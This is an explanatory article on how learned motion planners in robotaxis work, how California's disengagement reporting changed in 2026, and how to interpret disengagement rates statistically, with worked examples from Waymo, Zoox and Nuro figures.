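# Disengagements and the failure modes of learned motion planners in city driving

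## How a learned planner drives and who can take over

A disengagement occurs when a vehicle's self-driving mode ends during a trip, usually because a person takes over the steering, brake or accelerator. Engineers study disengagements to find faults, and California for years required companies testing self-driving vehicles to report them. Many disengagements raise questions about the motion planner, the part of the software that chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds. Engineers once wrote planners by hand, as rules and formulas. A learned planner makes these choices using a model trained on driving data or in simulation.

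A takeover alone does not identify the faulty part. The person at the wheel may have taken over because the planner made a bad choice, because the cameras missed a pedestrian, or only because they felt uneasy.

### One moment at a junction

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. A van is approaching with a cyclist behind it, and a pedestrian is standing at the kerb of the side street.

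A robotaxi first gathers data from its sensors. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type does in the company's cars. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, captures the three-dimensional shape of the scene. Cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights. Radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain or fog. A detailed stored map is another input. Perception software then turns the raw signals into a description of the scene, such as where a van is and how fast it is moving, that a cyclist is behind it, and where the road is free.

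Prediction estimates where each road user will go next. At Zoox, another robotaxi company, the prediction software gives each one a set of possible paths with a probability for each path, according to The Robot Report. The cyclist might get a high probability of riding straight on and a low one of turning. The forecasts usually reach about eight seconds ahead, and the software recalculates them every tenth of a second. The planner receives these forecasts with their probabilities.

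A planner's inputs and outputs are easiest to see in a research system. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) used UniAD, a driving model that goes from sensor data to a path. In every cycle, the planners received the tracked road users with six-second forecasts, a map of the space that vehicles are likely to occupy, a bird's-eye view of the drivable area, the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, and a command to go left, right or straight. They returned six waypoints half a second apart, so the plan covered three seconds. Because the time step is fixed, the distance between waypoints also gives the speed. Waypoints five metres apart mean 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h, and waypoints that get closer together mean braking.

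Control software converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The planner makes a new plan several times a second, so the car follows only the first part of each one. At a junction, for example, the planner can switch from going to waiting because the forecast of a van's movement has changed.

### Hand-written, learned and hybrid planners

Look built sixteen planners from textbook parts, each pairing a method that finds a path with one that sets the motion along it. The most successful in simulated driving starts with hybrid A\*, a search that joins short arcs a real car could steer and checks the car's whole footprint against obstacles. An optimiser then solves

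$$\min_{x,u} \sum_k J_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's state at step $k$ (position, heading and speed), $u_k$ is the steering and acceleration applied, and $f$ is a simple model of how a car moves. The cost $J_k$ adds up discomfort, unsuitable speed, distance from the path, closeness to other road users and departure from the drivable area. An engineer can raise a weight to give cyclists more room, and after a bad manoeuvre can look up which term outweighed the others.

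A learned planner acquires its driving behaviour through training rather than from a list of hand-written rules. In imitation learning, engineers feed the model recorded situations, compare its path with the one the human driver took, and adjust the model's parameters to shrink the difference. This captures habits that are hard to write down, but it also introduces characteristic errors. In reinforcement learning, the model drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties, and training shifts it towards actions that scored well. The model can crash there without hurting anyone, but what it learns depends on how closely the simulator matches real driving and which outcomes are rewarded.

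Many systems are hybrids in which a model proposes a path and hand-written rules select or correct it. Look collected published scores for one learned planner, Diffusion Planner, on a set of hard scenarios from the nuPlan benchmark. When the simulated traffic reacted to the car, the planner scored 69.2 out of 100 alone and 82.0 with refinement by rules. When the traffic did not react, the rules raised its score only from 76.0 to 78.9. UniAD's planner, which researchers usually class as learned, also passes its waypoints through an optimiser that pushes them away from space other vehicles are likely to occupy. Classing a planner as learned therefore doesn't specify which component determined the final path.

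Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov has pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training, as reported in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, though people often use the term for a single network that takes in camera images and outputs a path. In end-to-end training, the error in the final path passes backwards through every part of the system, and each part adjusts to reduce it. A system trained this way can still have separate modules, which help engineers investigate a takeover. They can check, for example, whether the perception module detected a cyclist. With a single opaque network, it is much harder to tell whether the system missed the cyclist or detected the cyclist but didn't respond.

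### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planner's output with a recorded human drive but never executes it. A closed-loop test executes the output, so each action changes the planner's next input. If a planner drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb, an open-loop test penalises it only slightly, because the next input still comes from the human's recorded position, whereas in a closed-loop test the planner must continue from where it drifted.

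Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently. In Look's open-loop test on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, the textbook planner with the smallest error strayed 0.735 metres from the human path on average, against 0.871 metres for the hybrid A\* planner and 0.947 metres for UniAD's planner. In closed-loop tests on the simulator HUGSIM, hybrid A\* scored 41.8 out of 100, the planner with the smallest open-loop error scored 34.9, and UniAD's planner scored 32.0. The study shows that closeness to a human path is a poor guide to how well a planner drives. It does not establish that hand-written planners are better in general, because seven of the sixteen textbook planners scored below UniAD's.

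Every planner in the HUGSIM test used the same output from UniAD's perception, so Look could also separate some planner faults from perception faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of them. Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner, which seems right. The other 151 are harder to attribute, because the textbook planner's failure could come from bad perception, a scenario that few planners could complete, or its own faults.

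Waymo calls a simulation "open-loop" when recorded traffic moves on regardless of what the car does. In nuPlan, the same setup is a closed-loop test with non-reactive traffic, because the simulated car carries out the plan. Whether traffic reacts matters a good deal in a left turn across a stream of cars, because an oncoming van can slow for the turning car only if the traffic is reactive.

### What companies disclose about learned planning

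Waymo gives the most detailed account. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative machine-learning model on the car that produces the trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model is trained to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one. A slide in *ML at Waymo* by Tsui (2026), the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, also lists driving actions among the outputs of the company's main model. Waymo trains the planner partly by reinforcement learning in simulation. Software also flags poor driving in the fleet's trips, and Waymo trains the model on improved versions of that driving.

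Waymo explained in August 2026 that the verifying layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop when a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this layer as based on AI too, so it only partly fits the textbook design, in which fixed rules check a learned model. Waymo doesn't report in either post how often the layer rejects a trajectory. That rate matters because each justified rejection is a planner error caught before the car acts on it.

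Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, defended the design in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He argued that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risk. He was speaking about competitors, and the argument suits a company that has already built the more elaborate system. Waymo's research papers aren't a reliable guide to how its cars work. Its EMMA model maps camera images directly to trajectories, but Understanding AI classes it as a research prototype and notes that Waymo's researchers reported poor spatial reasoning and heavy computing requirements.

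Tesla makes the broadest claim. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes a post by Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's self-driving software, saying that training adjusts one network all the way from the controls back to the sensor inputs. He says the network learns from human driving to make judgements such as whether to steer around a puddle or briefly enter an empty oncoming lane. The post, as Teslarati reports it, does not mention a separate check on the network's output, so it is unclear whether the cars have one.

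Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* describes Wayve as a supplier of driving software to carmakers. Wayve, too, trains a single model for the whole task, but its own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Understanding AI could find no details of how that sub-system works.

The evidence for Zoox is thinner and comes from job adverts. Zoox's *Senior Machine Learning Engineer* (2025) mentions tools for debugging "machine learning-based motion planners", and Zoox's *Software Engineer* describes a job developing imitation and reinforcement learning models that generate driving plans. Zoox is clearly building learned planners, but the adverts do not show how much of its robotaxis' driving depends on them.

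### Automation levels and who can step in

Who can take over depends on how a system divides the work with people. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by an association of vehicle engineers. Its central term, the dynamic driving task, covers steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operational design domain is the conditions the maker designed the system for, such as certain streets, speeds, weather or hours of the day.

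Three of the standard's six levels matter most here. At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and corrects the system. At Level 3 the system performs the whole driving task, but a person must be ready to respond when it issues a request to intervene, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures within its operational design domain, without a person having to intervene.

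These levels describe what the manufacturer designed the system to do, not how well it performs, so a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 while a safety driver supervises it. When the driver asks to take over, a Level 2 system must disengage immediately, but a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is through a tight curve.

The safety driver is a trained person in the driver's seat of a test vehicle. In the *Final Statement of Reasons* for its 2026 rules, the California DMV expects this person to monitor the surroundings, the vehicle's response and the automated system's behaviour, and to be able to take over immediately. The owner of a supervised consumer system has much the same job without a test programme's training or instructions. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, requires constant human supervision.

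A remote assistant guides a vehicle from outside it while the automated system does all the driving, so the assistant's help is an intervention but not a takeover. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Waymo has about 70 such assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is roughly one for every 43 vehicles, too few to watch each car continuously, though the ratio does not show how often the cars request help.

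No one outside the companies seems to know that figure. Seven US operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, refused to disclose it for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. They assured the senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but bad guidance can evidently get through, at least sometimes. The report cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

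A remote driver, by contrast, performs some or all of the driving over a wireless link. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive this way at up to 10 miles per hour. Delay matters more here than in remote assistance. The office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

Finally, the system can stop the vehicle itself. SAE International calls the result a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull over or halt in its lane. Several companies told Markey's office that their vehicles often stop this way when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time. A planner in a driverless car can therefore fail at the junction without any takeover. The car waits, an assistant suggests another path, and self-driving mode stays on.

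## What counts as a disengagement or intervention

The number of disengagements depends on how the term is defined. The same planner mistake at a junction counts as a disengagement if a safety driver takes the wheel, but not if a remote assistant's advice gets a driverless car moving again. California's definition, the best known, changed in 2026.

### How disengagements differ

Self-driving mode can end when the system detects a fault and asks the driver to take over, or when the driver acts first. Who acted first doesn't reliably show what kind of fault occurred. For example, if a camera fails, an alert driver may notice the car drifting and take over before the software raises an alarm. The log will then show a disengagement started by the driver but caused by hardware.

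Some disengagements are part of the test plan. A team may switch autonomous mode off at the end of a set stretch of road, or to check that the handover works. These events provide no information about the planner, but they look much like other disengagements in a raw log.

It is harder to separate takeovers that safety required from precautionary ones. Suppose the test car starts a left turn while an oncoming van is 55 metres away and travelling at 50 km/h. The van will arrive in about four seconds, but the turn takes five, so the safety driver brakes. The planner might have been about to brake too, or the van might have slowed, but the driver couldn't safely wait to find out. Engineers can only estimate afterwards whether the takeover was necessary.

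The person who intervenes may be in the car or elsewhere. When a remote driver takes control, self-driving mode may end even though nobody in the car has touched the controls.

### California's former definition

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies to report disengagements since 2014. Section 227.50 of its former rules defined a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to switch the mode off and take manual control immediately. For a driverless vehicle, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it. Companies also had to report who started each disengagement, what kind of road it happened on and whether it resulted from a planned test.

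Under this wording, switching the mode off at the end of a shift is not a reportable disengagement. But when the California DMV explained in 2026 why it was dropping the rule, it wrote that the rule had required companies to report "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary and routine ones. The agency's press release from February of that year, *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), is closer to the old text. It describes a disengagement as a safety driver taking control because of a technology failure "or other concern".

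The two accounts are hard to reconcile. The old wording left room for disagreement about when safe operation "requires" a takeover, and a cautious company could report every time its driver felt uneasy. The question about planned tests may also have led companies to include them. The DMV's 2026 account may therefore be a better description of what some companies reported than of what the rule required. This matters for the argument over the reform, because if companies reported routine events as a result of reading the definition differently, a clearer definition of disengagement could have kept those events out.

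In a 2020 paper on its public-road safety record, Waymo used "disengagement" more broadly than California did. It then simulated what would have happened without the takeovers. Disengagement counts in that paper and in California reports therefore don't measure the same thing, even when they come from the same car.

According to the California DMV, the state's reports also excluded simulation, private roads, other states and any system below Level 3, so takeovers by owners of driver-assistance systems never appeared. Companies also did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, the permit for commercial service. A company could therefore stop reporting a robotaxi's disengagements once it moved the car from testing into service, even if the car drove no differently. The DMV added that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

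### What replaced disengagements

The California DMV published the first draft of its new rules on 25 April 2025, took written comments until 9 June and held a public hearing in San Francisco the next day. Carmakers, technology companies, privacy and consumer advocates and local transport agencies attended, according to the DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. The draft used the term that would replace "disengagement" only in the rules for commercial service, and commenters asked the DMV to use it for testing as well. The DMV changed the draft twice and adopted the rules on 28 April 2026.

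The new term is "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", or system failure for short. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* defines it as a malfunction, in the automated driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the system from reliably performing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. The definition also covers situations where the system's driving is "degraded or inhibited".

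Under the testing rules, a company only has to report a system failure if the test driver responded by taking over the driving or bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. It must report these failures whatever its simulations predict, so it cannot leave out a sensor failure because a replay suggests that the car would have got through the junction anyway.

Each report gives the date and time, a plain-language description of the cause and the coordinates to four decimal places. Four decimal places of latitude correspond to about 11 metres, which is precise enough to place an event at a particular junction. The old reports gave only a type of road, such as "street" or "freeway". The addition of coordinates is the most useful change in the rules for anyone studying where in a city planners perform poorly.

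The reported causes are less precise. Companies choose from categories that include software issues, hardware issues, the actions of other road users, weather, traffic conditions, construction and lost communication. There is no separate category for planning, prediction or perception, so a "software issue" at a busy junction could be a cyclist that the perception software missed or a poor choice by the planner. The DMV can ask for more, including sensor data from up to 30 seconds before the event, the braking and steering commands, and video that shows which objects the system was tracking. Those records could help tell the two faults apart, but companies don't have to submit them routinely.

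### The arguments for the change

The California DMV wrote that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It wanted data on how well the systems perform, with less influence from operational decisions and "conservative safety practices". If two companies have identical software but one tells its safety drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, that company will report more disengagements and look worse, although its testing may well be safer. Disengagement reporting therefore gives companies a reason to discourage early takeovers.

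According to the DMV's summary, industry companies were "collectively opposed" to expanding disengagement reporting and argued that other measures are more directly connected with safety. Commenters also objected to the work of reporting routine deactivations. The DMV agreed, noting that disengagements, system failures and immobilizations overlap, but that only disengagements include cases where someone ends autonomous mode voluntarily or routinely.

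This is a good argument for removing the end-of-shift takeover from the count. It is weaker for precautionary takeovers, which include both nervous drivers taking over from a car that was doing fine and near misses that the driver stopped early. Excluding them all removes noise, but also some of the best evidence of poor planning, because drivers often respond to a planner's bad choices by taking over before anything breaks or collides.

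The new definition leaves a lot to the company's judgement too. The manufacturer's own employees initially decide whether the driver acted in response to a malfunction. If they read "malfunction" narrowly, the company will have fewer system failures to report. It must submit those from the previous year if it wants to change the conditions of its driverless testing permit, for example to enter a new area. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for commercial deployment has a similar requirement for Level 3 systems.

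Concerns about workload also led the DMV to drop a plan to require, with some permit applications, a full account of what caused each hard-braking event and what the company did about it. People would have had to collect and review the material by hand. The DMV kept the power to investigate individual incidents, which is useful once it knows which ones to examine.

### Does a bad decision count as a system failure?

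The left turn in front of the van is a difficult case. Suppose every sensor worked, the perception software detected the van, the prediction was accurate, and the learned planner still started the turn. The turn was a bad decision, but no component malfunctioned, and the planner produced the kind of output its training had led it to produce.

The wording seems to exclude a single poor choice in an otherwise normal drive. "Malfunction" ordinarily means that something failed to work as intended, and "on a sustained basis" suggests a more lasting problem. The DMV took the term from SAE International's standard, where a note ties it to faults and failures that stop a system from performing at full capability as designed.

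There is still a case for counting it. The definition includes degraded driving and does not limit how it arises. The permitted causes include traffic conditions and the actions of other road users, neither of which is a malfunction in the ordinary sense. The California DMV also says it wants to capture "safety-critical failures", and turning across a van seems to be one. It is also hard to argue that a planner drives reliably if it repeatedly accepts unsafe gaps.

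On balance, a company has reasonable grounds under the text for omitting a single bad choice and weaker grounds for omitting a pattern. Learned planners make the question harder. With a hand-written planner, engineers can compare the decision with the rule that should have produced it. If the code required a six-second gap and the car accepted four, the planner malfunctioned. A model trained on human driving may have no stated minimum gap, and without one, engineers have no obvious standard for deciding whether it worked as designed.

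The DMV could settle much of this with guidance or an example. Until it does, two companies could have the same takeover at the same junction and only one would report it. The agency can still send a company a preliminary information notice after a credible report from the public or another agency, or after an incident appears on a publicly accessible platform. A bystander's video could therefore prompt questions about a manoeuvre that the company had not reported, but the DMV would probably not learn of one that nobody filmed.

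### Hard braking and the 35 mph floor

Hard-braking reports avoid the argument about malfunctions because they rest on measurements. Under the testing rules, a company must report an event when the automated system brakes and all of these conditions hold:

- the vehicle loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, about 11 km/h;
- the deceleration exceeds 5 metres per second squared, roughly half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second;
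- the road has a speed limit of 35 miles per hour (56 km/h) or more.

The first two conditions interact. Speed lost is deceleration multiplied by time,

$$\Delta v = a\,t$$

so half a second at 5 m/s² removes only 2.5 m/s, which is too little. A car braking at that rate needs 0.6 seconds to lose 3 m/s, whereas at 6 m/s² half a second is enough. A brief touch of the brakes won't count, but a firm stop for a car pulling out will.

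The California DMV requires details that bear directly on the planner: the type of object the system perceived, its distance, how fast the gap was closing, and how hard the car braked. The object type can be "no recognized object", and a cluster of those entries would suggest that the cars were braking for things that weren't there. A cluster of short distances and high closing speeds would suggest late reactions, though it would not show whether perception or planning was slow.

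The speed floor excludes much of the city from this record. California's default limit in business and residential districts is 25 mph. A car travelling at that speed and braking at 6 m/s² stops in just under two seconds, over about 10 metres. If it does so for a pedestrian stepping out between parked vans, the event meets both braking thresholds but goes unreported because the street's speed limit is below the floor. City arterials with limits of 35 mph or more are still covered, so the data can include some dense traffic, but narrow streets with deliveries, cyclists and people crossing between junctions will be largely absent.

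The speed floor has a plausible rationale, since a sudden stop on a faster road puts following drivers at greater risk. But it makes the measure poorly suited to motion planners in city driving. A low count of braking events in central San Francisco would not show that the cars drove smoothly there, because the measure excludes braking below the floor.

The measure also misses cases where the planner fails to brake and the safety driver has to, because the rule covers only braking by the automated system. In the left-turn example, the stop is not a braking event, however hard the driver brakes. If the takeover also falls outside the definition of a system failure, the planner's mistake will not appear in any of the new monthly reports.

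### When each duty applies

According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some provisions took effect immediately and others follow in stages. The main reporting duties begin 120 days after the effective date. *USA*, a notice from the German testing company TÜV Rheinland, gives the effective date as 28 April 2026, so these duties began on 26 August.

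| What companies report | Which testing it covers | Applies from | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover or safe stop | With a test driver | 26 August 2026 | Monthly, by the first business day on or after the 15th of the next month |
| Vehicle immobilizations | Driverless | 26 August 2026 | The same |
| Miles in autonomous mode, for each vehicle | Both | 26 August 2026 | The same |
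| Hard-braking events | Both | 26 August 2026 | Monthly after the first report, by the 30th of the next month |
| Police notices of alleged traffic violations | Both | 1 July 2026 | Within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks the notice for priority review |
| Crashes | Both | 28 April 2026 | The federal crash-reporting deadlines |

September 2026 is the first full month under the new system, and companies must report that month's system failures, immobilizations and mileage by 15 October. The last annual disengagement reports covered the period up to 30 November 2025. If the old reporting requirement ended when the new rules took effect, takeovers from the roughly nine months in between may never appear in a regular public count. No fleet would then have reported under both definitions for the same period, so there would be no direct way to convert one count into the other.

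The reporting system no longer excludes commercial service entirely. In February 2026 the California DMV listed system failures and immobilizations among the proposed reports for both deployment and testing, but hard-braking events for testing only.

The police notices partly fill the gap on slow streets because they have no minimum speed. An officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal turn can now issue a notice to the manufacturer. But the number of notices will depend on where officers are and what they notice, and plenty of bad planning is legal. For example, an officer may see no violation when a car hesitates for a minute at a clear junction.

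### Remote assistance in driverless cars

When a car has no safety driver, much of the evidence of planner problems comes from the remote assistance centre. A request for help did not count as a disengagement under the old rules, because the car stays in self-driving mode while an assistant advises it. Companies don't have to report the request as a system failure under the new testing rules either, because those reports depend on a test driver's response.

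The DMV has collected more information about how remote assistance works than about how often cars use it. A company applying to test without a driver must describe what prompts a request for help, how quickly assistants respond and which data they see. It must also give the average and maximum communication delays. None of the monthly testing reports includes the number of requests. That number, especially with the reason for each request, would help researchers studying planners see where the software could not choose an action. More requests would not necessarily mean a worse planner, since a car that requests help early may be safer than one that continues despite uncertainty.

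The California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons*, published with the first draft, proposed an individual permit for every remote assistant and remote driver. The DMV dropped the permit for assistants after companies replied that assistants do not drive. It also cited the burden of issuing permits when staff turnover is high. Remote drivers still need a permit. Assistants still need training, and companies must keep records of assistants' driving licences.

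### Immobilizations and the Wuhan stoppage

California counts a driverless car as a vehicle immobilization if it has stopped in an active travel lane, cannot continue driving, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. An earlier version of the definition, shown in the markup of the California DMV's *Express Terms*, used the vaguer phrase "manual intervention", which the DMV replaced after companies asked what it covered.

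The final wording is clearer and narrower. A car that cuts its trip short and parks at the kerb is not immobilized, because it is out of the travel lane. A car that blocks a lane for ten minutes and then drives away on a remote assistant's advice also seems not to be immobilized, because nobody else had to drive it. However, the reporting requirements make this second case unclear. The California DMV lists a command from a remote assistant among the ways a vehicle may have left the lane, but if such a command was enough to move the car, the event does not appear to meet the definition. Some companies may therefore report these stops while others do not.

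Immobilization reports describe the obstruction in fair detail, including how long the car stood there, what staff tried first, how it finally left, and whether it stood on rail tracks or blocked an emergency vehicle. They do not have to include the cause, so a planner that could find no acceptable path, a failed computer and a lost data connection can all produce the same entry. The reports will be useful to a fire department but of limited use to someone studying planners, unless the DMV requests more information.

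Counting is difficult when many cars stop at once, as when at least 100 robotaxis came to a halt in Wuhan, China. In California, each car that met the definition would count as a separate immobilization, so a month with one such incident would look far worse than a month with 50 unrelated immobilizations. The reports have a field for incidents involving several vehicles from the same company, but it applies only when they block a lane within 50 metres of each other at the same time. Cars stranded across a city could fall outside it, although the matching times would reveal the pattern. A shared technical cause is more likely than 100 separate planning errors when so many cars stop together, so adding those cars to a tally of planner failures would be misleading.

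The UN regulation on automated driving adopted on 24 June 2026 requires manufacturers to monitor and report "occurrences", meaning safety-relevant events, once vehicles are in use. This suits driverless cars better than counting takeovers, because an event can qualify without anyone taking over. It also makes the results depend heavily on which events each manufacturer treats as safety-relevant.

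### Six events under the different definitions

The table applies California's definitions to six events. The former rule has two columns because its wording and the DMV's later description of it lead to different answers.

| Event | Former rule, as worded | Former rule, as the DMV described it in 2026 | Reportable system failure | Vehicle immobilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safety driver feels uneasy and takes over, though the car was driving safely | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
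| The planner turns into an unsafe gap and the safety driver takes over | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| A lidar sensor fails and the safety driver takes over | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A planned test ends and the safety driver switches the mode off | Probably not | Yes | No | No |
| A remote assistant suggests a path and the driverless car follows it | No | No | No | No |
| A driverless car stops in a travel lane and a worker has to drive it away | Yes, if safety required switching the mode off | Yes, once someone switches the mode off | No, because there is no test driver | Yes |

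Under Waymo's broader 2020 usage, a takeover by an uneasy driver would also count. A suggestion sent to the car remotely doesn't count under any of the definitions, even if the car was stuck for the same reason that made a safety driver take over the day before.

The unsafe gap is the most important row for learned planners. It was plainly reportable under the former rule, but its status now depends on how a company reads the word "malfunction". If reported takeovers in California fall sharply after August 2026, better planning will be only one possible explanation, because the new definition could lower the count even if the cars drove exactly as before.

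## Disengagement rates and what they can show

A count of disengagements means little without the amount of driving behind it. The rate is

$$r = \frac{k}{E}$$

where $k$ is the number of disengagements and $E$ is the exposure, the amount of driving in which one could have happened. California's reports measure exposure in miles, and people usually quote the inverse, $E/k$, as miles per disengagement. Hours or left turns would also work, and might suit city driving better, since a car creeping along a crowded street meets more hazards in a mile than a car on a freeway.

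### The last full year of California reports

The table covers December 2024 to November 2025, with Nuro's previous year for comparison. The counts and mileages come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, an analysis of the DMV's data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The next part explains how the intervals are calculated from the counts.

| Company | Disengagements | Miles | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
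|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 174 | 3,346,709 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Zoox | 20 | 1,213,646 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Nuro | 244 | 157,561 | 646 | 570 to 735 |
| Nuro, year before | 103 | 210,544 | 2,044 | 1,690 to 2,500 |

The group published these figures while opposing a ballot measure backed by Uber, Nuro's partner. Its averages follow from its counts, but it treats an average as a limit in its headline claim that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements occur at random, once every 646 miles on average, about a third of 700-mile stretches will have none.

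The three companies' mileages add up to 4.7 million, about half of the more than 9 million test miles that the California DMV announced for the year. The announcement does not divide that total into miles with and without a safety driver. The agency's announcement a year earlier, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), lists 3,945,171 test miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without one, for a total of 4,498,066.

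This split affects the rate because nobody in a driverless car is ready to take over. Suppose 12% of a company's test miles are driverless, as in the state total for that earlier year, and all its disengagements come from supervised cars. Dividing all its miles by those disengagements overstates its supervised miles per disengagement by about 14%. Consumer Watchdog doesn't say whether its mileages include driverless testing.

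### How much chance could change the figures

Zoox's cars could have driven the same roads for another year, with the same software and the same drivers, and had 15 disengagements or 26 instead of 20. The Poisson distribution describes this kind of variation. If the expected number of events is $\mu$, the probability of seeing exactly $k$ is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

The 95% interval for the expected count $\mu$ contains the values reasonably consistent with the 20 events Zoox reported. If $\mu$ were 30.9, the probability of 20 or fewer events in a year would be 2.5%. If $\mu$ were 12.2, the probability of 20 or more would also be 2.5%. The interval is therefore 12.2 to 30.9. Dividing 1,213,646 miles by each end gives about 99,000 and 39,000 miles per disengagement.

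So the figure of 60,682 looks precise but is compatible with true values that differ by a factor of two and a half. Waymo had almost nine times as many events, and relative uncertainty shrinks roughly with the square root of the count, so its interval is much narrower.

The calculation assumes that disengagements are independent and that the underlying rate stays constant. Neither is quite true of a test fleet. A faulty software release or a badly marked construction site can cause six takeovers in an afternoon, all from the same problem. When events cluster like this, the Poisson interval understates the real uncertainty.

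### Nuro's worse year

Nuro drove fewer miles in 2025 than in 2024 and had more than twice as many disengagements. The ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{244/157{,}561}{103/210{,}544} \approx 3.2$$

The uncertainty is easiest to calculate on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{244}+\frac{1}{103}} \approx 0.118$$

Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an interval of about 2.5 to 4.0, well above the ratio of 1 that would mean no change. Even if clustering made the variance of the counts four times the Poisson value, the interval would widen only to about 2.0 to 5.0, so clustering would not make bad luck a plausible explanation.

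Nuro's disengagement rate therefore almost certainly rose, but that doesn't mean its planner got worse. A car might disengage once every 4,000 miles on quiet suburban roads and once every 500 miles on busy city streets. If it does 14% of its driving on the busy streets, it averages about 2,000 miles per disengagement. If that share rises to 74%, the average falls to about 650 with the same software. Those road figures are invented, but they reproduce Nuro's change almost exactly.

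Nuro may have moved its testing onto harder streets, since it was preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and the carmaker Lucid that it hoped to open in San Francisco. It might also have fitted new sensors, tried new software or told its safety drivers to take over earlier. Or the planner might have got worse. The annual totals can't separate these explanations. An analyst would also need at least the mileage on each type of road and the software version in each car.

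### Zero events and zero miles

A company with no disengagements at all hasn't shown that its rate is zero. When the expected number of events is $\mu$, the probability of seeing none is $e^{-\mu}$, which drops to 5% when $\mu$ is almost exactly 3. After $E$ miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore

$$r_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{E}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a car that drives 30,000 miles without a disengagement could still have a true rate of one per 10,000 miles. It would have to drive about 182,000 miles without a disengagement to show that its rate was no worse than Zoox's average for 2025.

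The same rule helps explain an estimate by the research organisation RAND, quoted by Consumer Watchdog, that proving safety in terms of deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions. Americans drive very roughly 100 million miles for every road death, so a fleet would need some 300 million miles without a death just to show that it was probably no worse. Disengagements appeal to analysts partly because they are much more common than deaths, which means a fleet can produce a usable disengagement rate in months.

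Tesla logged no autonomous test miles on California's public roads in 2025, for the sixth year running, according to EVXL's *Tesla vs. Waymo* (2026), which cites a Reuters investigation of DMV records. Without test miles, we can't calculate a disengagement rate or use the rule of three to put an upper limit on it. Tesla's customers drove many miles with its supervised system in those years, but California's reports don't include those miles.

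### Why Zoox's rate doesn't make it better than Waymo

In the 2025 figures, Waymo's disengagement rate was about 3.2 times Zoox's, with an interval of roughly 2.0 to 5.0. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but the difference does not by itself show that Zoox had the better driving system. In both years' announcements, the California DMV warned that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis" across companies. There are at least four good reasons to take the warning seriously.

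Disengagement rates are hard to compare between companies, most obviously because the cars drove different routes. Robohub noted in discussing some of the earliest reports that city streets with pedestrians are much harder than highways, and that many teams did most of their testing outside California. A company can therefore have a good California rate because it does its difficult testing elsewhere.

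Companies also give their safety drivers different instructions. Robohub noted that companies typically tell drivers to disengage if they have any doubts, but that what counts as a doubt varies between drivers and between companies. According to *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024), one analysis of California reports up to 2020 found that test drivers had started 80% of disengagements, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution. At that share, if a company halved its driver-initiated disengagements by persuading drivers to wait a little longer, its total would fall by 40% without any change to the car.

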